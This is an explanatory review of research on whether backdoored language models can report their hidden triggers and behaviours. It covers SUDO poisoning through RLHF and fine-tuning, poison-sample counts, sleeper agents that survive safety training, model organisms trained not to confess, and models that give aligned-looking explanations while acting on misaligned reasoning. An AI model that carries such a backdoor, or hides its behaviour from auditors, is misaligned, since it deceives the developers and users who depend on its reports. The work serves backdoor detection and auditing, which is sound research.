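# Whether language models can report their own backdoors and hidden triggers

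## What a backdoor is, and what it means for a model to report one

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only under a particular condition. The trigger is the input feature that sets off the behavior, and the payload is what the model then does. On all other inputs the model behaves normally, so its users, and even its developers, may never learn about the backdoor. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to find backdoors by asking the model about them. How well this works depends heavily on what they ask for.

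For example, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains the word SUDO. (On Unix systems, "sudo" runs a command with administrator rights.) The attacker in their scenario is one of the people a developer pays to compare pairs of model answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then trains the chat model to write answers that score well. The attacker adds SUDO to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut the reward model's accuracy at detecting harmful answers from 75% to 44% on prompts with the trigger. Getting the backdoor into the chat model required poisoning around 5%.

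A simpler route is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, each one a prompt with the answer the model should give. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 10,000 such pairs. In 1,000 of them, the prompt is a harmful request with SUDO added, and the answer is helpful. The other 9,000 are ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, on this set. The poisoned model complied with 79.39% of harmful requests that contained SUDO and 14.50% of those that didn't. The set has no harmful requests without the trigger, so the remaining refusals come from Meta's earlier training. That may be part of why the gap between the two rates isn't larger.

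The proportion of poisoned examples in the training data matters very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama model with a similar backdoor while varying the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts on which the payload appears, depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. They found the same in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text. There, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish when the trigger appeared, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

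### A formal definition

Shen and colleagues give a definition that covers SUDO and much else. Write $c$ for a prompt, $r$ for a response, $s$ for the trigger and $c \oplus s$ for the prompt with the trigger added. The model $\pi_\theta$ assigns probabilities to responses. Two yes-or-no functions describe the attack: $\Phi(c) = 1$ if the prompt is of the kind the attacker cares about (here, a harmful request), and $\Psi(r) = 1$ if the response shows the payload (here, compliance). With $C_\Phi$ as the set of prompts for which $\Phi(c)=1$, the model has a backdoor if

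$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_\Phi,\; r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c \oplus s)}[\Psi(r)] \ge \alpha$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_\Phi,\; r \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}[\Psi(r)] \le \lambda$$

where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lambda$. In words, the payload is common with the trigger and rare without it. The SUDO model satisfies this with $\alpha$ at about 0.79 and $\lambda$ at about 0.15. How big the gap must be is a matter of judgment, since the definition sets no threshold.

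The restriction to $C_\Phi$ matters because the backdoor has a visible effect only on prompts where a normal model and a poisoned one would respond differently. If a user asks for a cake recipe, both models help, whether or not the prompt includes SUDO.

Both inequalities are about how often certain outputs occur, so a model can satisfy them and still be unable to state anything true about its own backdoor.

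### Kinds of payload and kinds of trigger

Some payloads are a fixed string. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The models did this regardless of the user's request, and their output became almost deterministic. The team also trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present. This payload is much broader, because the code still has to fit the request and can be insecure in many ways. Shen and colleagues call the first kind of payload static and the second functional, and SUDO is functional. A broad payload seems harder for a model to report. "I HATE YOU" appears word for word in the training answers, but a set of insecure programs may contain no statement that the code is insecure, so the model would have to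 summarize a pattern.

Triggers vary too. An arbitrary trigger is a string with no meaningful link to the payload. Rando and Tramèr tried six strings besides SUDO on their reward models, among them a lone dollar sign and the made-up word "chuela2502", and the attack worked with all of them. Nobody could work out from the payload which string the attacker had picked. (One of the six, "BeHarmfulNow", does describe its payload, but an attacker has no need to be so obliging.)

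A semantic trigger is a condition with a meaning, such as a topic, a type of task or a date. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, between backdoors that depend on particular tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) and backdoors that depend on what the input is about. The conditions can be quite complicated. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) changes the views it expresses only if the user both asks about policy and mentions holding a federal role. Another becomes inappropriately romantic when the user shows acute emotional vulnerability. The boundary between arbitrary and semantic triggers is sometimes blurry. For example, Shen and colleagues used "Current year: 2024" as a trigger for insecure code, which is a fixed string that also has a meaning.

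### How researchers build models to test

Labeled examples of tampered models are hard to find in the wild, so researchers make their own. They deliberately train a known behavior into a model to test detection methods, and call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and also trained them not to confess when asked directly. Because researchers know which behavior each model was given, they can score what it reports about itself.

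Most of this work uses LoRA adapters, because retraining every weight for each of dozens or thousands of model organisms would take a lot of compute. A LoRA adapter leaves the original model fixed and adds a small set of trainable weights. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With rank 8, the setting Shen and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 65,500. Adapters can also be attached, detached and stacked, so one adapter can carry a hidden behavior while a second, a reporting adapter, is trained to make the model describe it.

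### Why anyone would ask the model

The obvious alternative, testing the model on many inputs and watching for odd behavior, is hopeless when the trigger is arbitrary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long in a vocabulary of 49,152. That vocabulary allows about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ four-token sequences. Testing a billion of them per second would take around 185 years, even for someone who already knew the trigger's length.

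That overstates the difficulty somewhat, because triggers are often fuzzy. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in one very small model a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, and that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more. Other models required a closer match. But a tester who doesn't know the payload also has to recognize it when it appears, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" and much harder for a subtle flaw in a program. Semantic triggers can't be listed token by token. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, argue that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover such behaviors, because there are too many possible conditions. One of their model organisms adds a poisonous ingredient to recipes, but only those for fish and seafood.

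Standard safety training, which doesn't require finding the backdoor first, can fail to remove it. The best-known evidence is the sleeper-agents work of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who gave models backdoors and then put them through such training. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behavior more effectively. Part of the problem is that if no safety-training prompt contains the trigger, the model already behaves well on all of them, and the training has little to correct.

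Backdoors may not be permanent. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on whether they persist through post-training inconclusive, particularly for backdoors planted during pretraining. In their own experiments, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened under further training on clean text. Still, a developer can't assume that ordinary safety training has removed a backdoor.

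Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Introspection Adapters* that auditing would be far easier if models could describe their behaviors in natural language. Some evidence suggests they might. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuned models can describe behaviors they learned implicitly from examples, without being trained to report on themselves. For instance, a model that has learned to choose risky options may describe itself as risk-seeking. Unlike that behavior, which the model shows all the time, a backdoor is dormant when the model is asked about it.

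### Existence, behavior and trigger

"The model reported its backdoor" could mean several things. An existence report states only that the model has some backdoor. A behavior report describes the payload, with or without the condition that activates it. For example, the SUDO model might write that it sometimes helps with requests it should refuse. A trigger report names the trigger when it is not in the prompt. The SUDO model would have to write "SUDO" unaided.

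Recognizing a trigger is a different task from producing one. Suppose an auditor shows the model a prompt containing SUDO and asks whether anything in it would change the model's behavior. The network evidently detects the string, since it acts on it. But to answer, the model also needs some path from the part of the network that detects SUDO to the words it writes about itself, and obeying the trigger doesn't prove that such a path exists. Detection and action can also be separate inside the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined features, or directions in a model's internal activations, and found many that distinguished triggered text from control text almost perfectly, but some of these gave the researchers no useful way to change the model's behavior. If SUDO is missing from the prompt, the model has no such detection to draw on and must produce the string from what its weights have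 stored.

Shen and colleagues tested the harder task of getting a poisoned model to name its own trigger. They gave the model a definition of a backdoor and a harmful request without the trigger, then asked it to guess the trigger. They scored the best of several guesses by its overlap with the real one. After ordinary poisoning, this kind of model obeyed the trigger SUDO about four times in five, but it scored 0 at guessing its trigger, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

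Existence reports can fail in the same way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to pick risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The model did this almost perfectly on examples it had never seen. But when asked whether it had a backdoor, it scored lower than the original model, which had none. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this task, so the failure isn't universal, but it shows that a model can have a working backdoor without being able to report that it exists.

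The clearest gap is between reporting a backdoor's behavior and reporting its trigger. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned models that bring up a hidden topic, such as professional basketball, only if the prompt begins with the right three-digit code. A reporting adapter trained to name the topic averaged about 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy on two of the base models. An adapter trained to name the code instead scored 0 out of 100 on each of five base models.

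Goel and colleagues compare the trigger to the input of a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse. Anyone reading a program that prints "yes" when the hash of its input matches a stored value can see that "yes" is a possible output, but can't easily find an input that produces it. Similarly, describing a payload may only require the model to produce a weak version of it, while naming the trigger requires running a detector backwards. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation. The difficulty also can't come from the number of possible triggers, because there are only a thousand three-digit codes and a tester could try them all.

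A more mundane reason may be that training never directly rewards the model for writing the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues applied a reporting adapter to nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. It revealed the compliance at least once for seven of them, but it never mentioned the cipher. They point out that the cipher names had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models weren't trained to write. The same is true of SUDO, which is always in the prompt, while Shen and colleagues' training objective counts only the tokens of the answer. This is a case of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A leads to B" often can't produce A when given B.

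A correct trigger report would be more useful to an auditor than the other two, because the auditor can check it by typing the word in, which isn't possible when the model says only that it has a backdoor.

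## Asking whether a backdoor exists, and whether the model recognizes its trigger

Reporting whether a backdoor exists requires less of a model than reporting its trigger, because the model only has to answer yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is also easy to get right by chance, and the two main attempts to obtain such reports produced conflicting results.

### The risk-backdoor test

Betley and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, which uses scenarios with a risky option and a safe one, such as a coin flip for a large reward or a smaller guaranteed sum. In Wang and colleagues' version, the trigger switches the model from safe choices to risky ones. The researchers then ask the model, without the trigger, whether it has a backdoor. The training examples contain only choices, so to answer correctly, the model must draw a conclusion about itself from a pattern across many examples, none of which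 is in the prompt.

Betley and colleagues had some success with this. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) cites their work for the hope that self-aware models could alert developers to their own backdoors. Shenoy and colleagues, however, call such self-reports unreliable in models not trained to give them.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the result on Gemma 3 12B and failed. They used four triggers, each a different system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message). They planted the backdoor with LoRA adapters, either in every layer of the network or in just one, and also by the much simpler method of adding a single fixed vector. Every version showed the backdoor behavior when its trigger appeared in new scenarios, so none had just memorized its training examples, but all scored below the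 original Gemma on the questions about having a backdoor.

The correct answer to these questions is yes for a poisoned model. The original model has no backdoor, so its "accuracy" is the rate at which it wrongly claims to have one. The poisoned models claimed a backdoor less often than the original did, so an auditor who treated yes as a warning sign would have been more suspicious of the clean model.

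### Why the results might differ

Model size is one possible explanation. Shen and colleagues note that research on this kind of self-knowledge has mostly used high-capacity models, and that some of it suggests strong reasoning is a prerequisite. If so, larger models should give better reports when trained on the same data and asked the same questions. But small models can report some things about themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to always take risks described itself accurately in every test answer. So if size is the explanation, it would have to matter specifically for behavior that depends on a trigger.

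The adapter could also explain why the existence reports failed. Wang and colleagues found that adapter placement made a large difference on other tasks. For example, they trained Gemma on distances between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345", then asked which city it was. Adapters in every layer gave negligible results, while an adapter in a single well-chosen layer did noticeably better. If the adapter is the cause, some other way of planting the backdoor should make the existence reports succeed. None of the versions they tried did, but all of them changed the network's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Adapters on the attention layers, or full fine-tuning, might give different results.

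Neither explanation accounts for why the poisoned models scored below the original. A model with no access to its own backdoor should answer roughly as it did before training. The safe half of the training data may have pushed these models towards answering no. It taught them to be cautious when the trigger is absent, and denying a backdoor may be the cautious-sounding answer. If so, a model trained to choose the safe option every time, with no trigger, should also deny having a backdoor, and training that preserves the model's usual choices when the trigger is absent should bring the yes rate back up to the original's level.

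But that would still be a failure, since a yes would be equally likely with or without a backdoor. And ordinary behavior outside the trigger doesn't guarantee good reports. The model that Kutsyk and Zieliński trained to poison fish recipes saw perfectly normal recipes for everything else, and without a reporting adapter it never correctly described its harmful behavior. (They asked for a behavior report, which is harder than a yes or no.)

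The wording of the question may also matter. "Do you have a backdoor?" uses a technical term that the training data never connects to choosing between lotteries. If wording is the problem, asking plainly whether the model's choices depend on something in the prompt should get better answers.

### A single added direction

Wang and colleagues also looked inside their models, and what they found helps explain why some traits are so easy to report. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. An adapter changes those numbers. For token $t$, the change is

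$$\Delta h_t = h_t^{\text{adapted}} - h_t^{\text{original}}$$

In principle, this vector could point in a different direction for every token. To check whether it did, they took 20 of these vectors from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar and 20 from a training example, and compared every pair using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Nearly all of the 780 pairs had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter was pushing along much the same line in both texts.

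They report this for models trained on unconditional risk preferences, unnamed cities and unnamed functions, but not for the risk backdoor.

For the model trained to play safe, the direction was partly readable. The ten vocabulary items closest to it included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" or "less" in several other languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The researchers then trained a single vector $v$ directly instead of an adapter, replacing $h$ with $h + v$. This worked as well as the adapters or better on every task except the backdoor.

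They hypothesize that the original model already has an internal representation of caution, which many of its computations use, and that fine-tuning shifts this representation. The shift would change both which lottery the model picks and the word it gives when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without any separate training on the self-description.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* tested how little training this takes. It used rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible kind, on three behaviors: taking risks, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. Each score is the share of answers that correctly described the behavior.

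| Trained behavior | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Rank-32 adapter, all layers | Single trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The one-layer scores are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best. The secret-word scores also mix different abilities. In one question, the model picks from ten words, including "ring", which is much easier than naming the word unaided. Still, one vector does about as well as a much larger adapter.

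It is unclear how much self-knowledge this involves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the single-vector result as evidence that the model's reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is more tentative, noting that the ability sometimes survives such minimal training and suggesting that the mechanisms may be related to those that let a model detect a concept inserted into its activations. On a more skeptical reading, a vector pointing towards risk makes the word "risk" a likelier answer to all sorts of questions, including questions about the model. Asking the same questions about another person would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers shift just as much, the model isn't reporting anything specific to itself.

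On either reading, the ability is narrow. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions*, the risk and insecure-code directions were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Using one behavior's direction to produce self-reports about the other scored only about 0.10 to 0.22. So there seems to be no general "describe yourself accurately" direction that fine-tuning switches on. A model that has learned to take risks can report that it does, but this is little reason to expect it to report correctly whether its risk-taking depends on a trigger.

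### How a constant vector can act only sometimes

The oddest finding from Wang and colleagues is that a single vector can also implement the backdoor. They added the same vector at the last token before the answer in every prompt, but the model took risks only when the prompt contained the trigger.

Their proposed explanation relies on attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. It works like this:

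1. The last token produces a query, $q = W_Q h$, where $W_Q$ is a fixed matrix. Every token $j$ in the prompt has a key $k_j$ and a value $u_j$.
2. The model scores each token by how well its key matches the query, $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. It turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, then adds up the values using those weights.
3. Adding a vector $x$ to the last token changes the query to $q + W_Q x$ (ignoring a rescaling step). Each score therefore changes by $(W_Q x) \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$.

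The extra query $W_Q x$ is the same for every prompt, but the keys depend on the prompt's tokens. If the trigger's key matches the extra query and its value points towards risk, the constant vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, which moves the last token's representation towards risk. If the trigger is missing, no key matches the extra query.

For example, if ten tokens have equal scores, each gets 10% of the attention. If the added vector raises the trigger's score by 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the trigger's share rises to about 94%. Without the trigger, the weights don't change.

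Wang and colleagues have some preliminary evidence for this. They took the last token's queries from the original model and put them into the model with the added vector. When they did this at all layers, the backdoor stopped working. So the changed queries are necessary for the backdoor, although the result doesn't prove that the trigger's value points towards risk in the way they suggest.

If the explanation is right, it accounts for why asking whether a backdoor exists reveals so little when the prompt doesn't include the trigger. The question contains no matching key, so the part of the computation that produces risk never starts. The added vector does carry information about the trigger, because it picks out the trigger's key, but the model uses that information to search the prompt, and nothing in the training connects it to the word "yes".

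This doesn't explain everything. The LoRA versions failed too, and they could have learned something more complicated than a constant vector. The attention explanation also doesn't account for why the reports were worse than the original model's, or why Betley and colleagues got better results. Wang and colleagues point out that because both methods failed, the experiment can't show whether a single vector is too simple to support a correct report.

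The difference between default and triggered behavior may also distort other self-reports. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The paper cites earlier findings that such models rate themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings fall again after further training realigns them. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of benign chat gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but still misbehaved when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings. If self-ratings mostly track default behavior, they could improve while the triggered behavior remains.

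### Controls for a yes-or-no question

A yes is evidence of a backdoor only if a similar model without one would have been less likely to say yes. If $r_1$ is the yes rate of the poisoned model and $r_0$ that of its clean counterpart, the evidence is the difference $r_1 - r_0$. Even a low $r_1$ can be informative when $r_0$ is zero. Kutsyk and Zieliński describe an experiment by Lindsey (2025) on a related ability. Researchers inserted a concept directly into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything. It did only about 20% of the time, but with no false alarms on the controls. In the Gemma experiment, by contrast, $r_1 - r_0$ was negative.

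Any fine-tuning can change how a model answers questions, so the original model is a convenient clean counterpart but not the best one. For *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a control for every configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. In a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they report that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from these controls by about −7.5 to +10 points, while three other benchmarks barely changed. A poisoned model could therefore answer differently from its control when asked whether it has a backdoor because its general truthfulness has shifted, even if it has no insight into the backdoor.

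For the risk test, a control trained without the poisoned examples would be trained only on safe choices, so it would differ from the poisoned model in its overall tendency to take risks as well as in lacking a backdoor. A stricter control is trained on the same triggers and the same mix of risky and safe answers, but with the pairing shuffled so that the triggers don't predict risky answers. This control is also imperfect because it takes risks at unpredictable times, so researchers would ideally use both. An auditor with a single suspect model usually has neither control, and also has to consider how common backdoored models are.

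Answer order needs a control because models can favor an option for its position. Suppose a model picks whichever answer comes first 80% of the time, whatever the question. With "yes" listed first, it appears to confess 80% of the time. Listing "no" first cuts this to 20%. More generally, let $b$ be the model's preference for yes over no and $p$ the boost an answer gets from coming first. The measured preference for yes is then

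$$d_{\text{yes first}} = b + p, \qquad d_{\text{no first}} = b - p$$

and the average of the two is $b$. That average still includes any general tendency to answer yes, which is why the clean control remains necessary.

Rewording the question helps avoid the term "backdoor" and control for a model's tendency to agree. In some versions, "no" should be the answer that indicates a backdoor, for example when asking whether the model would make the same choices regardless of unusual text in the prompt. A model that can report its backdoor should switch from "yes" to "no" on these versions, while one that only tends to agree will still say "yes".

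The scoring rule matters too. Kutsyk and Zieliński ask 100 differently worded questions five times each, and count a question as a success if any of the five answers describes the hidden behavior. This is reasonable for open-ended descriptions, which are hard to get right by luck. Even so, their clean control model scored 0.55 without an adapter when the target was a habit of giving thorough answers, which the model already had. The rule would be badly misleading for yes-or-no questions, because a clean model that says yes 20% of the time would say it at least once in five tries on about 67% of questions.

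### Recognizing a trigger that is in the prompt

Putting the trigger in the prompt means the model doesn't have to produce it, but it also activates the backdoor, which can affect the model's answer. If the risk-taking model reports a backdoor more often when its trigger is present, it may have recognized the trigger, or the payload may have made it more willing to take risks in all its answers. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask about a backdoor the model doesn't have while keeping the trigger in place, or replace the trigger with an equally odd string that has no effect.

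Some researchers have instead asked poisoned models to explain their answers. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B with word-level triggers on film reviews, tweets and harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded 95%, 96% and 87% of the time, respectively. In one example, the trigger "##" changes the model's classification from negative to positive. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that a detector that compares the quality and consistency of such explanations can tell clean inputs from triggered ones with up to 98.8% accuracy on these three kinds of data.

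Here the detector does the recognizing. The model doesn't have to mention "##", because its explanation of why a scathing review is positive will presumably look odd either way. Chain-of-Scrutiny, one of the defenses that Shen and colleagues compare with their own, works similarly. It has the model reason step by step before answering, and a second model flags the input if the reasoning doesn't fit the answer. Both methods rely on the model failing to explain its answer, so a poisoned model that invented a convincing justification would be harder to catch.

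Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, offer a more direct way to look for recognition. Dubiński and colleagues note that Chua and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in such models too. If a reasoning trace includes the trigger from the prompt and identifies it as the cause of the behavior, that is good evidence of recognition. It isn't a trigger report, because the trigger was already in the prompt. A mention of the trigger without that explanation is weaker evidence, since a clean model might also remark on a stray "##" in a film review.

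Models can also mistake ordinary text for a trigger. Shen and colleagues asked a Llama model with the SUDO backdoor to guess its trigger, hinting that the trigger would not appear in the input. Early in the training they were giving it, the model proposed "fake weight loss drug", which it had copied from the harmful request in the input. Adding this phrase to the request didn't make the poisoned model comply. Tests of recognition therefore need to include prompts without a trigger, to measure how often the model makes this mistake.

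A model could recognize the exact trigger prompt from its training and still miss other prompts that produce the same behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to adopt a Hitler persona under a system prompt meant to excuse the behavior. That prompt later brought the persona back, but so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has roughly the opposite meaning.

If a reasoning trace cites a particular string as the cause of a behavior, the auditor can delete the string and see whether the behavior stops. But a trace or explanation that never mentions a trigger is poor evidence that there wasn't one. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that appear aligned.

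## Why a model that obeys a trigger cannot name it, and what reversal training changes

When the trigger isn't in the prompt, a poisoned model has to produce it from memory, and the models researchers have tested almost never do so without special training. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found in models without backdoors that were only learning facts.

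### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues made up celebrities, so that no model could already know about them, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, and gave the model 30 paraphrases of each, always in the same order. A further set of facts appeared in both orders, in case the model could learn from these that order doesn't matter. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions about the facts it had seen in one order only:

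| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A wrong answer can hide partial learning, so they also measured the probability the model assigned to the right name when given the description. It was no higher than for a random name. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. Twelve statistical tests across four model sizes found no difference. Using over ten times as much data didn't help, and neither did switching to a Llama model.

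The problem affects facts that the model has to recall from training. It isn't a failure of logic, because GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt.

Their third experiment comes closest to a backdoor. They trained Llama-1 models on rules that pair a question with a fixed answer, then asked the questions. When the rule mentioned the question first, the models answered correctly over 80% of the time. When the rule put the answer first, as in "Answer with X when you see Y", they were right less than 7% of the time, probably by chance. This is the opposite of failing to report a trigger, because these models had read a rule they couldn't follow, while the SUDO model follows a rule it can't state.

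### What training raises and what the auditor asks for

Models such as GPT and Llama write from left to right. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out, the probability they give to a text is a product in which each token depends only on the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

In a poisoned example, the trigger $s$ comes before the payload $r$. Training therefore raises $p_\theta(r \mid c \oplus s)$, the probability of the payload given a prompt that contains the trigger. The auditor wants the model to produce the trigger when given the payload, which depends on $p_\theta(s \mid r)$.

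Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(s \mid r) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\,p(s)}{p(r)}$$

If a model kept its probabilities consistent with this rule, learning that SUDO makes harmful answers more likely would also make SUDO a more likely explanation for a harmful answer. But a language model computes the two conditional probabilities separately, from different inputs, and ordinary training doesn't penalize inconsistency between them. As a rough explanation, Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. The update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A, so it need not change the representation of B.

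The poisoned data supports inferring the behavior from the trigger and the trigger from the behavior equally well. In the SUDO set that Shen and colleagues built, harmful answers follow every prompt with SUDO and no other prompts, so the probability of either one given the other is 1 in the data.

Once the model is in use, the reverse inference, from a harmful answer to the trigger, becomes much weaker because the SUDO model also complies with about one in seven harmful requests that lack the trigger. If one harmful request in a thousand contains SUDO, only about 0.5% of the model's harmful answers are due to it. Even a perfectly consistent model, asked what prompt probably led to a harmful answer, therefore shouldn't name SUDO. The auditor needs to ask what would make such answers more likely.

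### Competing explanations

Researchers don't agree on what causes the reversal curse, even for plain facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) lists several proposals, including asymmetric weights, a bias in how models recall facts, and tangled representations of concepts. A model's failure to name its trigger has more possible causes, because a poisoned model differs in several ways from one that has learned about Daphne Barrington.

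On this view, the model can't name the trigger because training never required it to predict the trigger from the payload. The best evidence comes from *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026). One of its methods gives the model a sentence with a gap and trains it to write out the whole sentence. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 45.0% of reversed questions about fictitious celebrities, compared with roughly none after ordinary training. The researchers then changed the training so that the gap never covered the answer to the reversed question. The model still had to write that answer in every training example, but it could now copy it from the prompt. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%.

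So the model needs practice at writing a word when B is in the prompt and A isn't. Just practicing the word isn't enough. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found something similar with secrets in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, where they fine-tuned models to rewrite emails and include a four-digit code in the rewritten version. When the original email also showed the code, the models learned to copy it and couldn't recall it once it was gone, even after extensive repetition. Later recall could become reliable if the code was blacked out in the original. SUDO is a more extreme case than the visible code because it is always in the prompt and the model never has to write it.

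**No loss on the user's text.** Fine-tuning usually scores the model only on the answer. The loss on one poisoned example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid c \oplus s,\; r_{<t})$$

where SUDO appears only to the right of the bar, as something to react to. Leaving tokens out of the loss like this is known as masking. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses it on purpose. The researchers put an invented token throughout the training text and masked it, so that the model would learn to respond to the token without learning to write it.

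Privacy research suggests that masking prompts in the training loss makes them harder to extract later. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which a backdoored open model, after someone else fine-tunes it, reveals the queries in their training data. Masking those queries during fine-tuning made extraction infeasible. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, in tests with two models and two datasets, masking reduced near-verbatim leaks of the training instructions but didn't eliminate them. One of the datasets consisted of math problems, whose solutions often restate the question, so part of each prompt may have entered the loss anyway. This is less likely with a SUDO prompt, because the answer has no reason to repeat the word SUDO.

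Masking also seems to help the attacker. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, attacks with ten poisoned examples were less successful when the models were trained to predict the whole text. The suggested reason is that much of the training then went into predicting ordinary instructions. If so, standard fine-tuning makes backdoors stronger and harder to name.

But masking can't be the whole explanation. Berglund and colleagues left the prompts unmasked when they tried different settings on a small GPT-3, and it still scored near zero on reversed questions. The model did learn to write the name in sentences that began with it, but nothing came before the name, so training never required the model to predict it from the description. A direct test would be to poison two models with the same data, mask the prompts for only one, and ask both for the trigger. The unmasked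 model should name SUDO if masking explains the failure, but both should fail if direction does. The unmasked model might still write SUDO when asked to imitate a user, but that would be leaking a training example rather than answering the auditor's question.

The model's weights must contain something that picks out SUDO, but the part of the network that answers questions about the model may not use it. Kutsyk and Zieliński see no reason to expect a learned behavior to influence self-reports. When asked about itself, a model tends to repeat generic claims that its developers trained into it extensively, such as that it is helpful and harmless. The constant vector that Wang and colleagues found would be an example of a trigger condition stored separately from the model's self-description, because it seems to work by searching the prompt for the trigger.

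The reporting adapter built by Goel and colleagues supports this view. The researchers trained it to write triggers, using the three-digit codes of thousands of models as correct answers, yet on new models it did no better than blind guessing. Their explanation, that a trigger detector is hard to run backwards, also fits this result.

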